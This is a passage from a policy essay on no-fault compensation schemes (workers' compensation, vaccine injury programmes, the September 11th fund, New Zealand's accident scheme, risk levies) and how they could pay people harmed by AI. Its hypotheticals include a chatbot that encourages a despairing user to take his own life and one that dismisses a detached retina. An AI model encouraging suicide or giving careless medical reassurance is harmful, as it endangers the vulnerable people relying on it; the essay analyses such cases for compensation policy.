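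Payments can differ enormously between schemes. At about the time of the September 2001 attacks, a man blinded by a mugger in Maine could have received at most $7,500 from the state's programme. People injured in the attacks received nearly $400,000 on average, and many of them had much milder injuries.

### An exchange of rights

Before workers' compensation, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. The employer could reply that the worker had also been careless, had accepted the danger by taking the job, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. Under workers' compensation, the employer pays for injuries that arise from the work, and the worker may not sue for more. *The Fate of "No-Fault" in America* (Gaskins, 2003) calls this the pioneer no-fault scheme. Most American states had one by about 1920, and conflict between employers and employees contributed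 to its adoption.

Suppose 100 workers each lose $100,000. In court, 40 of them win full damages and their lawyers keep a third, so the workers take home about $2.7 million in total. Employers pay $4 million in damages and another $1.5 million to their own lawyers. A scheme that paid all 100 workers $50,000 each and cost $300,000 to run would save employers $200,000 and nearly double what the workers receive. The 40 who would have won in court would each get about $17,000 less, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

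In 1913 the American legal scholar Jeremiah Smith objected to the new scheme. He asked why workers should be an exception if liability should depend on fault, and, if it should not, why everyone else hurt without fault on either side should be refused the same rule. Rabin thinks every proposal for a new group of no-fault claimants raises Smith's question again.

The exchange gives a partial answer. A legislature can let two groups trade rights to their mutual advantage without first deciding what everyone else deserves. Carol has little ground to complain about the trade, because she had no right to sue anyone and so gave nothing up. This argument comes closer to justifying a fund that excludes her than corrective justice or luck egalitarianism does.

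Pedestrians and robotaxi companies could make a similar trade. It could include even Omar, because before his accident he could not know whether the company whose car hit him would turn out to be careful or careless. But the companies would have to pay for it, since taxpayers who never had a claim to trade would otherwise pay and get nothing in return. The terms would also need scrutiny. Workers could organise and press legislators for better benefits, but the people whom AI systems will injure next year cannot, because they do not know who they are. A company with good lobbyists might therefore get immunity from lawsuits for very little money.

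Even on fair terms, the trade is not specific to AI. Pedestrians could make it with ordinary taxi companies, and patients with hospitals. Workers' compensation depends on the employment relationship, whatever machine was involved. In most American workplaces, an employee hurt by a collapsing shelf after an AI system sent them under it can claim on the same terms as a colleague hurt by a forklift.

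### Protection of an industry

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power, because companies feared enormous claims and could buy only limited insurance. It created the vaccine compensation programme in 1986, after manufacturers threatened to leave the market for fear of ruinous lawsuits. In September 2001 Congress wanted to save the airlines, and the law that created the compensation fund for victims of the 11 September attacks also limited the airlines' liability to their existing insurance.

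The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) identifies two essential parts of the programme. People with vaccine injuries can petition a federal court for compensation without proving fault, and manufacturers are shielded from liability. The wish to keep manufacturers in business explains the shield but not the compensation. The reason for paying victims is that the shield takes away a right they would otherwise have, and a legislature that removes people's rights for the public's benefit owes them something in return.

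*Tort and Social Welfare Principles* (2003) describes the September 11th fund in these terms, as an assured payment that softened the effect of the limit on airline liability. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the original fund, disagrees. In *Final Report*, he, Biros and colleagues reply that Congress could have limited the airlines' liability without creating a fund, and left the courts to decide whether the limit was constitutional. That is a fair point about what Congress had the power to try, but it does not show that taking away the families' claims and offering them nothing would have been just.

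*Rationalizing Vaccine Injury Compensation* (Mello 2008) discusses legislation in which Congress gave producers of pandemic vaccines near-total immunity from lawsuits but did not let people injured by those vaccines claim from the existing compensation programme. If a pandemic flu vaccine paralysed one person and an ordinary seasonal one paralysed another, only the second could claim from the programme, even though both may have been vaccinated partly to protect others. The wish to protect an industry can therefore lead to unequal treatment even among people injured by vaccines.

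An AI company that wanted similar protection from lawsuits would have to show that the public needs its product and that lawsuits would drive the product off the market. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions using public money to underwrite private technological risks when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. Tran also reports that major insurers are piloting policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. If companies can insure against everyday mistakes, they have little need for legal protection from claims over them.

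Protection makes more sense for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, reactor owners across the country must contribute, which brings the total available to more than $15 billion. If damages exceed that total, victims depend on Congress to provide more.

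Suppose ten AI developers had a similar arrangement, each with $1 billion of insurance and a duty to contribute up to $2 billion after a disaster. If one developer's system shut down a power grid in winter and caused $40 billion of losses, the pool would provide $21 billion, just over half. If the victims could sue only that developer, and it had $5 billion in assets besides its insurance, they would collect at most $6 billion. So the victims could do better under a limit on liability, provided that the other companies had to contribute. But the pool would pay nothing to people who froze because an ice storm brought down the power lines.

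### Risks that some people run for others

Many vaccines also protect people who never receive them, because someone who does not catch a disease cannot pass it on. But a few recipients suffer serious harm. HRSA puts the rate at about one compensated person per million doses. Its figures for 2006 to 2024, 11,050 awards and just over 5 billion doses, work out to about two per million.

The principle of reciprocity holds that people who benefit when others run a risk should help those who are harmed. Benbow makes a related argument from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character traits they express. Benbow argues that a society shows compassion, justice and prudence when it pays people who were harmed after making a virtuous decision to be vaccinated. *Fair Compensation for Rare Vaccine Harms*, a Hastings Center essay written while Covid vaccines were still in trials, gives a more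 practical reason. Many Americans were worried about being harmed and might have refused the vaccine, so a promise of compensation could have helped persuade them.

Reciprocity is less persuasive as a reason for excluding other people. Suppose a one-year-old suffers brain damage from a measles vaccine, and a six-month-old, too young for routine measles vaccination, suffers the same damage from measles. Other people owe something to the first child, whose vaccination helped to protect them. But the second child had no chance to contribute, and both children will need the same lifelong care. An additional payment to the first child could recognise that contribution without making the second child's care depend on having made one.

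The principle also fits the vaccine programme imperfectly. The programme covers adults vaccinated against tetanus, who protect only themselves because the disease does not spread from one person to another.

Some people take risks with AI for the sake of others. A patient who lets a hospital try a new diagnostic system on her may help make it safer for later patients, who therefore have good reason to want her looked after if it harms her. She would have the same claim if the hospital were testing a new drug.

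Omar's position is less clear. Suppose a city's robotaxis hit 10 pedestrians a year, where human drivers would have hit 20. Omar is one of the 10, and human drivers might have missed him. Marchisio's comparison with vaccines seems apt, since the change that blinded Omar made other pedestrians safer. But a city could also halve its accidents by sending traffic down a different street, and the few people hurt there who would otherwise have been safe would have as good a claim as Omar.

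Most commercial uses of AI are less like vaccination. Ruth asked a chatbot about the flashes in her eye for her own benefit. The company may have learned something from her conversation, but that hardly means she ran the risk for other people.

### Solidarity after an attack

The September 11th fund became law 11 days after the attacks. By the end of its original work, it had paid $7.049 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. The average death award was more than $2 million. Feinberg and colleagues report that 97 per cent of the bereaved families chose the fund, giving up the right to sue the airlines.

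Rabin explains why the courts would have served these families badly. The claims could have bankrupted the airlines, and the trials could have lasted for years. Passengers' families might also have won while the families of people in the buildings lost, because a hijacking was easier to foresee than hijackers flying a plane into a tower. Courts routinely draw such distinctions. After the New York blackout of 1977, a man who fell in the dark could not recover damages from the electricity company because his landlord was the customer. People barely noticed that decision, but Rabin thinks they would have found similar distinctions intolerable after September 11th.

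These are good reasons to prefer a fund to tort after a very large disaster. They could apply equally to a faulty AI update that injured thousands of people at once and to a dam burst. They do not justify treating victims of terrorism better than people with the same injuries from other causes.

In *The Case for Specially Compensating the Victims of Terrorist Acts*, Rabin and Sugarman ask what about terrorism should entitle its victims to more than tort and social welfare programmes already offer anyone killed or seriously injured. In his own article, Rabin uses as a test case a fire at a Rhode Island nightclub in February 2003, when a band's fireworks set light to foam on the walls, killing 100 people and injuring almost 200. The owners and the band had little money or insurance, and state law limited the town's liability to $100,000 for each claimant. The victims were as innocent as those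 of September 11th, the public sympathised with them, and they were very unlikely to recover their full losses in court.

Feinberg and colleagues accept much of this objection. They find it hard to justify giving $2 million to a family bereaved at the World Trade Center and nothing comparable to one bereaved by the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, just because an American planted that bomb. They defend the fund as an expression of the nation's shared grief and horror after attacks that, like Pearl Harbor, were a historic shock to the whole country. They don't think it can be defended by looking at its victims. On this view, critics who complain about who was excluded have misunderstood what the fund was for.

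Replacing a dead parent's earnings is different from building a national monument. A nation may mourn some deaths more publicly than others, and few people object when one disaster gets a monument and another does not. But the children of someone killed in the nightclub need the money just as much. Awards that rise with the victim's income are also an odd way to express shared grief. Firefighters' widows asked why they were receiving less than stockbrokers' widows, and Feinberg and colleagues conclude that equal payments might be better in future. They also advise against creating a permanent fund in advance, because they think only another shock on the same scale could justify a fund.

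Sympathy doesn't always last, either. *In Case Terror Strikes America Again* (2012) recounts that Congress compensated people for property lost in the War of 1812, then changed the law after complaints that the commissioner in charge was too generous. By contrast, Congress reopened the September 11th fund in 2011 for people made ill by the debris and toxins, and has since provided money to pay eligible claims through 2090. In 2025 the fund received 3,698 claims from responders and 6,716 from survivors, a group that includes people who lived or worked nearby. The responders have a claim based on reciprocity as well as solidarity, since they ran the risk to help others. An office worker's payment can depend on proving, more than two decades later, that she was inside the fund's boundary, while a friend with the same cancer who worked outside it gets nothing from the fund.

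Other schemes group victims differently. Israel gives the families of people killed by terrorists the same benefits as the families of soldiers killed on duty. Northern Ireland's scheme, as Rabin describes it, pays victims of all kinds of violent crime on a fixed scale, as an expression of public sympathy. American programmes for crime victims also treat terrorism as one kind of violence among many.

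Widening the group in this way removes the distinction between New York and Oklahoma City, but Patrick Atiyah, an English legal scholar, thought special compensation was unjustified even for the wider group. Britain already had social security, so Atiyah asked why crime victims should receive more than other people in need. If ordinary benefits were too low, he thought the government should raise them for everybody. Rabin mentions that at least five American states allowed officials to refuse compensation to victims who had earlier committed unrelated crimes. These victims may attract less sympathy, but their injuries cost just as much to treat.

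An attack carried out with AI could provoke the same solidarity as an attack with explosives. If a hostile state used AI agents to cut off power to hospitals, the public might well want to support the patients' families because of the attack itself, and it would matter very little that the weapon was AI. A robotaxi accident or a chatbot's bad advice is much more like the nightclub fire.

### Harm that the state helps to cause

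American states require children to be vaccinated before they attend public schools. Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, cites this compulsion, along with the public benefit, as a reason to treat injured people fairly. The legislature knows that a few children will be seriously harmed, but not which ones, and it makes it hard for their parents to refuse. It should therefore make sure those few do not bear the losses alone. This argument covers a child harmed by a compulsory tetanus vaccination, which reciprocity does not. It also distinguishes that child from the baby with measles, because no official exposed the baby to the disease.

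Some people extend the reasoning to crime and terrorism, arguing that the state has failed in its duty to keep the public safe. Rabin points out that American courts generally refuse to recognise such a duty when victims sue the police. The argument would also be hard to limit, because it seems to justify compensating anyone injured by random violence in a public place. A government does much less to cause an injury by failing to prevent it than by requiring people to take the risk.

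For AI, the reason applies to state-approved trials in which officials relax the usual protections, as in the sandboxes that Tran discusses. It also applies when public bodies use AI on people who have no alternative. Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to check the claims of 500,000 people on disability benefits, and every year it wrongly stops payments to 500 of them. One of them, Irene, falls behind with her rent and loses her home before the agency corrects the mistake. She could not have taken her claim to another agency with better software.

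If the system saves the agency $20 million a year, and the 500 people lose $10,000 each on average, the agency could compensate all of them for $5 million and still save $15 million. If it pays nothing, part of the public's saving comes from people like Irene. That is a strong reason for a scheme that pays her without proof that someone was careless, and it gives her a claim against the state that someone evicted after losing a private-sector job does not have.

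But the agency might have saved the same amount by replacing experienced staff with a crude points system, and the people whose benefits it wrongly stopped would have lost as much as Irene did. A scheme for harmful mistakes in benefit decisions would treat them and Irene alike. If the scheme covered only mistakes made by AI, the agency would have an incentive to use whichever method left it with fewer victims to pay.

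The state plays a much smaller part in ordinary commercial use. It lets companies sell chatbots but does not make anyone use them. Robotaxis are a harder case, because an official has to approve them for the roads and pedestrians cannot easily stay off the streets. Yet the state also tests and licenses human drivers. If a licence were enough to make the state responsible for Omar's injury, the state would also be responsible for the injuries that licensed drivers cause.

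## General social insurance, and charging AI firms for the risks they create

New Zealand's public accident scheme does pay for injuries that licensed drivers cause. It also covers falls at home, rugby injuries and many medical mishaps, and claimants don't have to prove fault. The scheme opened on 1 April 1974, and no other common-law country has gone so far in replacing injury lawsuits with public cover. It excludes most illness, so it would pay Nora and Omar but not Carol.

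### The Woodhouse Report

Before the scheme, injured New Zealanders could sue only if somebody had wronged them, usually through negligence. Workers' compensation was nominally 80 per cent of lost earnings, but most workers received far less because the legal maximum did not rise with prices. Other schemes helped crime victims and people poor enough to pass a means test. In 1967, a royal commission under the judge Owen Woodhouse proposed replacing all of these with one scheme for every injured person (Connell, *Justice for Victims of Injury*).

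Woodhouse's leading principle was community responsibility, which the 2024 European design for an AI fund borrows. *The Enigma of Community Responsibility* (Gaskins, 2015) quotes the two arguments behind it. The first is that society benefits from its citizens' work, so it should support people who are willing to work but physically unable to. The second is that everyone takes part in activities that injure a predictable number of people each year, so everyone should help support "the random but statistically necessary victims".

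The second argument applies well to Omar, because a city that allows robotaxis can predict that they will hit a few pedestrians, though not which ones. The first also applies well to Carol, because it depends on whether she can work and not on what blinded her. Yet Woodhouse left illness out of his proposals for a practical reason. *Community insurance versus compulsory insurance* (Connell, 2019) explains that he thought injuries were the more urgent problem and that his proposals would "leave the way entirely open for sickness to follow".

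New Zealand has not extended the scheme to illness. Its Law Commission, chaired by Woodhouse, recommended the extension in 1988, and a bill to enact it reached Parliament in 1990. A new government took office that year and made the scheme less generous instead.

### How a claim works

Suppose Nora lives in Auckland and earns NZ$60,000 a year when the self-driving car hits her. (Sums are in New Zealand dollars until the discussion turns to charging AI firms.) Her doctor sends a claim to the Accident Compensation Corporation, or ACC, the public body that runs the scheme. ACC checks that the law covers her injury, but it doesn't need to read the car's log or find out who tested the software.

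If she cannot work, ACC pays her 80 per cent of her earnings, or $48,000 a year before tax. It also pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and gives her a lump sum for permanent impairment. She gets nothing for pain and suffering, which the scheme stopped compensating in 1992.

Most claims are much smaller. ACC's *Injury claim statistics* show that it accepted 2,103,485 new claims in 2025, and that 93 per cent of claims were for treatment alone. It accepted 65 per cent of the new claims within a minute, but complicated claims, including those for injuries from medical treatment, took 39 days on average. Active claims cost $6.9 billion that year, including $2.9 billion in weekly payments to 163,266 people who could not work.

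In exchange, Nora cannot sue for compensation. She could still seek exemplary damages, which punish a defendant for outrageous conduct, but Connell explains that New Zealand courts no longer award them for inadvertent wrongs. A developer might have to pay them if it knew its car failed to detect pedestrians at dusk and skipped the tests anyway, but not if it forgot to run the tests.

According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the High Court called this exchange a social contract in a 2016 case. Gaskins (2023) replies in *Woodhouse Heresies* that the contract was a later invention, and that Woodhouse never offered his scheme in return for lost rights. The disagreement matters for Carol because she had no right to give up in exchange, but community responsibility would still include her.

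Geoffrey Palmer, a legal scholar and former prime minister, wrote in 1994 that New Zealanders care how much compensation they get, not whether the wrongdoer pays it. Connell disagrees, pointing out that Parliament has since told criminal courts to order offenders to compensate their victims in most cases. In a 1999 referendum, 92 per cent of voters supported more restitution for victims. But the same question also covered hard labour and minimum sentences, so the result is poor evidence of what people think about careless drivers or software firms.

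### Who pays the levies

Three levies and general taxation fund the scheme. The rates below exclude sales tax and come from ACC's *Levy results*. ACC's *Levy Rate Report 2024* (2024) explains what each levy covers.

| Who pays | For which injuries | Rate in 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and the self-employed | Injuries at work | $0.69 per $100 of earnings, on average |
| People who earn | Earners' injuries outside work | $1.52 per $100 of earnings |
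| Vehicle owners | Injuries on public roads | $131.94 per vehicle, on average |
| Taxpayers | Other injuries to people outside the workforce, and part of the cost of treatment injuries | No separate rate |

The work levy varies with the activity. According to ACC's *About classification units*, ACC sorts businesses into 539 classes, combines these into 142 risk groups, and sets a rate for each group. ACC's *Levy Guidebook* gives a rate of $0.88 per $100 of wages for growing kiwifruit and $1.73 for farming sheep. An employer would pay $528 a year to cover a kiwifruit picker on $60,000 and $1,038 to cover a shepherd on the same wage.

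These levies do not always cover the cost of the injuries. ACC reported a deficit of $7.2 billion in 2024, mainly because its estimate of the future cost of existing claims had risen by $8.7 billion to $60.2 billion. The causes listed in the Otago Daily Times' *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit* include slower rehabilitation and court decisions that widened the scheme's boundaries. Anyone who wants the scheme to cover illness has to take these costs into account. But they don't show that excluding illness is fair, since a government could also control costs by paying everyone somewhat less.

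### The line between accident and illness

The boundary affects people harmed by AI as well as Carol. Ruth lost the sight in one eye after a chatbot told her she was only tired. She had a detached retina, which nobody had caused. If a doctor had wrongly told her to wait, she might have had a claim for a treatment injury. But those rules concern registered health professionals, and a chatbot is not one, so she would probably have to rely on ordinary welfare benefits.

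Vincent draws on the legal scholar Richard Lewis to show how hard it is to define an accident. It is unclear whether an accident must be sudden, come from a single event, or be unforeseeable. Back pain from one bad lift seems to be an accident, and back pain from ageing seems not to be, but a warehouse worker's back pain from ten years of lifting too many boxes on an AI system's instructions falls somewhere in between.

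Vincent's own scheme would avoid the problem by dropping the category and basing benefits on serious deprivation. Vincent also doubts the value of paying for pain that has passed when the same money could support someone who cannot work. New Zealand doesn't pay for past pain either, but unlike Vincent's scheme, it excludes most illness and pays more to people who earned more.

Vincent would also stop anyone from suing for damages on top of these benefits. This is harder to accept, because letting Nora sue the firm that wronged her need not take anything from Carol.

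### A crash, a suicide and a refused loan

The scheme works best in cases like Nora's crash, because she would be entitled to the same compensation whether a human driver, a careless software firm or a blameless one caused it.

Chatbots raise harder cases. Suppose Daniel talks to one for months about his despair and takes his own life after it encourages him to. New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* (2010) covers mental injury that results from a covered physical injury and, within limits, mental injury caused by certain crimes or by work. It withholds most payments after a suicide unless a covered mental injury led to it. If Daniel's distress had none of these causes, his family would probably receive no payment for his death.

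It is less clear whether they could sue the chatbot's maker. New Zealand courts have allowed claims over psychiatric illness that the scheme does not cover. But the scheme bars lawsuits over injuries it covers, even when nobody receives money for them. A court might decide that the scheme covers Daniel's death, and the family would then receive no payment and be unable to sue.

Suppose a bank's AI system confuses Grace's credit record with a stranger's and refuses her a mortgage. By the time the bank corrects the mistake, the house she wanted costs $40,000 more. The scheme pays nothing because she has no injury. The bar doesn't apply either, so she can use whatever rights privacy or consumer law gives her.

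So the scheme would cover the crash, probably not the suicide, and certainly not the refused loan. A special regime for AI could cover all three. It would then compensate Grace but not a customer whose records a bank clerk had mixed up by hand.

### Two ideas of insurance

Politicians have also disagreed about what the scheme is for. Connell describes a long contest between community insurance, in which the public takes responsibility for its injured members, and compulsory insurance, in which the state makes everyone hold an accident policy.

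The difference affects who should pay. Around 1990, employers complained that they supplied nearly 70 per cent of the scheme's money although fewer than 40 per cent of its payments were for work accidents. That complaint is reasonable if the scheme is an insurance policy, but much weaker if the money is a contribution to looking after injured citizens, much as people without children pay taxes for schools. The government sided with the employers in 1992, and a 1998 law partly privatised the scheme. The left reversed the privatisation soon after winning the 1999 election.

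Community insurance gives a reason to pay Carol as well as Nora, but no special reason to charge robotaxi companies, since everyone shares the losses that come with progress. Compulsory insurance gives a reason to charge the companies for the risks they add, but it offers little to a person born blind, who never had a chance to insure against blindness. A government can combine the two by using community insurance to decide who receives money and compulsory insurance to decide who pays.

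### Paying by loss and charging by risk

In tort, the same payment compensates the victim and charges the injurer. In 1967, the year of the Woodhouse Report, the American law professor Marc Franklin proposed separating these two functions in his article *Replacing the Negligence Lottery*. Under his system of compensation with "selective reimbursement", a fund would pay injured people and then recover money from only some of those responsible for the injuries.

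This separation removes one of the better arguments for a special AI regime, since a legislature could charge AI firms without reserving the money for their victims. Vincent reports a related exchange between Guido Calabresi, an American scholar of law and economics, and Jane Stapleton. Calabresi suggested that reformers may concentrate on accidents because the law can deter them. Stapleton replied that deterrence does not justify leaving out people whose needs have other causes.

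New Zealand only partly separates compensating victims from charging firms for risk. A firm's work levy reflects injuries to its own workers, so a chatbot company with safe offices pays a low rate however many users its product harms. If the product injures someone at home, earners or taxpayers pay. Connell cites a 2018 article whose title asks whether the scheme is "a let-off for manufacturers", and for injuries to the public it largely is.

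An AI levy could fill that gap in either of two ways. It could recover the cost of each past injury from the firm responsible, as Franklin proposed, or it could charge each firm every year for the injuries its systems are likely to cause. An annual charge does not depend on the firm surviving until its victims claim. It also avoids much of the luck that troubled Waldron, because two equally dangerous start-ups would pay the same even if only one had caused an accident.

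To set the levy, an agency would have to estimate how much harm AI causes, but it would not have to settle the cause of every claim. Suppose the wrong medicine injures 10,000 patients a year, at a total cost of $400 million. The fund compensates all of them. Investigators then examine a random sample of 500 cases and conclude that 40 of the injuries, or 8 per cent, would not have happened without an AI system's advice. The agency charges the makers of such systems 8 per cent of the total cost, or $32 million.

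This is a large advantage over a fund for AI victims alone. The investigators may still have to guess what a doctor would have done unaided, but a wrong guess changes the levy slightly and does not leave a blind patient without money. The method is imprecise, though, because with a sample of 500, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $22 million to $42 million. The sample also shows only how much the industry as a whole should pay, not each firm's share.

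### When levies are too crude

How a levy is divided among firms matters because it makes a firm safer only if the firm pays less when it is safer. Suppose ten robotaxi companies are the same size. Nine can each expect to cause $2 million of injuries a year, and the tenth, which has worse sensors, can expect to cause $6 million. Better sensors would cost the tenth company $2.5 million a year and reduce its injuries to $2 million. They are worth buying because they would prevent $4 million of harm a year.

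The agency could charge all ten companies the industry average of $2.4 million each. It could charge each company for its own expected harm. Or it could mix the two, because a company's own record may be too short to be reliable. If the agency gives a company's own expected harm a weight of one half, the tenth company pays half of $6 million plus half of $2.4 million, or $4.2 million.

| Weight on the company's own risk | Tenth company's levy now | Levy with better sensors | Saving |
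|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| One half | $4.2 million | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Three quarters | $5.1 million | $2 million | $3.1 million |
| All | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The sensors cost $2.5 million, so buying them saves the company money only under the levies in the last two rows. All four levies raise the same $24 million from the industry before the change and can pay victims equally well, so they differ only in how much they encourage companies to improve safety.

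New Zealand's experience suggests that governments tend to set levies below full cost, towards the top of such a table. ACC (2024) proposed work levies for 2025/26 that were 27 per cent below the full cost of the injuries it expected that year, partly because it was using up surplus reserves and partly because of a limit on how fast levies may rise. A 27 per cent discount would cut the saving in the third row from $3.1 million to about $2.3 million, so the company would keep its old sensors.

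Motorcyclists get a far bigger discount. Their levies met 28 per cent of the cost of motorcycle injuries until July 2026, when the share rose to 33 per cent, and it will reach 37 per cent in 2027. *Consultation on 2025/26*, by MBIE, the ministry that advises on the scheme, mentions stable levies and the public interest among the aims that officials weigh against full funding. AI companies, which have more lobbyists than motorcyclists do, would no doubt ask for similar treatment.

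Woodhouse's deeper objection to charging industries according to their injuries, as Gaskins explains, was that modern production is too interconnected for anyone to say which industry caused which injury. For example, a patient may get the wrong dose because the software was poor, the ward was short of nurses and two drugs came in similar boxes. This is a good reason to distrust levies that look exact. It is a weaker reason to charge nothing to a firm that could prevent many injuries cheaply, and Woodhouse himself wanted drivers to pay extra.

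Levies based on claims can also reward firms for hiding harm. One remedy is to base levies on precautions instead. From July 2026, New Zealand motorcyclists who complete an advanced training course get 25 per cent off their levy, whether or not they have ever crashed. An AI company could earn a discount by passing an independent test of how well its cars detect pedestrians in poor light. But the test would have to be rigorous, because companies would quickly learn to pass a weak one.

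A levy also can't replace safety rules. Woodhouse ranked preventing injuries above compensating people for them, and Gaskins thinks later governments mostly forgot this. A national prevention strategy that began in 2003 concentrated on injuries that were expensive for ACC, such as serious rugby injuries, and ended in 2013 after achieving little. An agency that paid only for physical injuries might similarly neglect chatbots that caused mainly psychiatric harm, because it wouldn't have to pay for that harm.

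### Disasters and the limits of insurers

A levy has its greatest theoretical advantage over tort when a firm could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose an AI developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million a year, or 4 per cent of the expected harm. A levy could charge it the full $500 million a year.

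But the odds are unknown. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, the right levy would be $50 million, and if it were 1 in 100, the levy would be $5 billion. Nobody yet has the kind of data on these disasters that ACC has on sheep farms. Tran argues that both the likelihood and the severity of many AI risks are uncertain. Even a correct levy would take a thousand years to raise $500 billion, before interest, so victims of an early disaster would depend on the state or on contributions from other firms, like those that American nuclear operators owe each other.

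Some people hope that insurers will price the risks AI firms create. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect its customers, require safety measures and refuse to cover the riskiest firms. But insurance also weakens a firm's own reason to be careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

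Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. At other times they have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply only on paper and conceal information that could be used against them. Trout expects insurers to help less with small accidents that harm a product's own users, because the fear of losing customers already gives firms a reason to be careful. Insurers could help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where optimism and competition for market share encourage firms to be less careful.

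Trout therefore recommends compulsory insurance for a few leading AI developers that covers only catastrophes. A single specialised insurer would provide it, ideally one that the developers owned jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that covers only that developer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so may have a commercial interest in the subject, though the proposal would give the business to one specialist instead of opening a large new market to all insurers.

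If developers jointly owned their insurer, each would have a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one firm's disaster. But they would also share an interest in keeping premiums low. A public agency would not have that interest, though ministers who want to attract AI companies might put pressure on it. Neither body is likely to price a risk well if developers can keep their test results secret, so whichever one sets a levy on catastrophic risk would need the legal power to inspect developers.

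### Harm across borders

Payment by loss works well when a foreign company causes the harm. Nora can collect from ACC without hiring a lawyer abroad, whether an American or a Chinese firm wrote the car's software. Tran gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient might win a case against the local firm, but the American developer's liability is still legally unsettled.

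Charging AI firms is harder, because if the company that caused an injury has no office or assets in the country, the public may have to bear the cost. New Zealand's bar on suing for personal injury makes this more likely. vLex's *High Court reaffirms New Zealand's stance on suing for personal injury* reports that in a 2016 case involving DePuy, a maker of medical implants, the High Court held that the bar applies even when the conduct behind an injury took place abroad.

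The bar mentions only proceedings "in any court in New Zealand", so injured people may try to sue overseas. When some did so in England, DePuy argued that the bar should defeat their claims there too (*Allen & Ors v Depuy International Ltd*, The National Archives). An injured New Zealander who sues a foreign AI firm overseas could face the same argument.

A government could collect the levy on sales within its borders, much as it taxes imported goods. If a chatbot company had 500,000 paying users in New Zealand and its advice was expected to cause $3 million of injuries there each year, the levy would be $6 per user per year. A large company would probably pay it to keep selling there. But if users download an open model for free, there is no sale to tax. The agency could charge businesses that build products on the model, and the fund would have to cover the remaining injury costs.

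The problem is worse for poorer countries, which may have neither a general scheme that could pay victims first nor a market large enough to make foreign developers accept a levy. Tran warns that relying on private insurance would deepen inequality between countries with strong insurance markets and those with weak ones. An international fund could help, and Tran compares possible models from nuclear power and vaccination. But the countries with the largest AI companies would have to agree to charge those companies, and these countries are competing with each other.

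### A public stake in AI companies

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). The companies would hand over shares instead of cash, and a public fund would hold them. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5 per cent annual dividend would bring in $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American.

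The payment requires no proof that an AI system caused harm, so Nora, Carol and a healthy millionaire would all receive the same amount. Sanders argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, and that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource. This argument has little to do with compensation, because if he is right, even someone whom AI has only helped is entitled to a share.

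Equal payments are a very inefficient way to compensate people for losses. Over 60 years Nora would receive about $60,000, which is less than 4 per cent of the $1.6 million that her blindness costs her. The same $350 billion could pay $50,000 a year to seven million people who cannot work because of injury or illness. However, Sanders says that the fund could eventually help to guarantee health care and a decent standard of living for everyone, which would bring it closer to general social insurance.

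The tax also doesn't reward safety, because careful and reckless companies would both give up half their stock. The bill relies instead on control by a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them. According to Sanders's office, the commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people". That might stop a dangerous product that a levy would only make more expensive. But the commission would also be responsible for a fund whose payments to voters depended on the companies' profits, and the fund would bear half the cost of any later levy on them.

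The fund would also tend to shrink when people needed it most. The public would own half of the shares, so it would lose money if their value fell, although Sanders's office says that the companies, and not the federal government, would bear the losses. If an AI disaster injured thousands of people and halved share prices, a 5 per cent dividend would fall to about $500 a person.

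## Which AI losses should count

A special regime must specify which losses it will pay for. Most of the proposed funds are meant for accidents like Nora's, but other people could also call themselves victims of AI. They include a user whose depression a chatbot deepens, a good job applicant rejected by screening software, and a translator left without work by a translation system. A hostile state might also use AI to attack thousands of people at once.

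| Group | Did someone violate a right? | Can money repair the loss? | Can the person show that AI caused it? | Does general cover respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physically injured people | Sometimes | It pays for care and lost earnings | Often after a crash, less often after bad advice | Partly |
| People harmed psychologically by chatbots | Sometimes | It pays for treatment | Seldom in a single case | Partly, and often less than for physical injury |
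| People wrongly refused jobs or credit | Yes, if the decision was discriminatory | It replaces income but leaves the insult | Rarely without the decision-maker's records | Hardly at all |
| Workers whose jobs AI replaces | Usually not | Largely | Often unclear | Yes, for a limited time |
| Victims of a large AI-enabled attack | Yes, the attacker did | Depends on the loss | Usually, for direct harm | Depends on the loss |

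Physical injuries are the easiest losses for a fund to handle, but even they include both Nora, whom a careless developer wronged, and Omar, whom nobody wronged. The other groups of losses differ from physical injuries much more than these two cases differ from each other.

### Harm to the mind

A company that knows its chatbot encourages suicidal users and does nothing about it wrongs those users, much as the developer that skipped its tests wronged Nora. But someone who becomes lonelier over a year of pleasant conversations with a chatbot may have no complaint against anybody.

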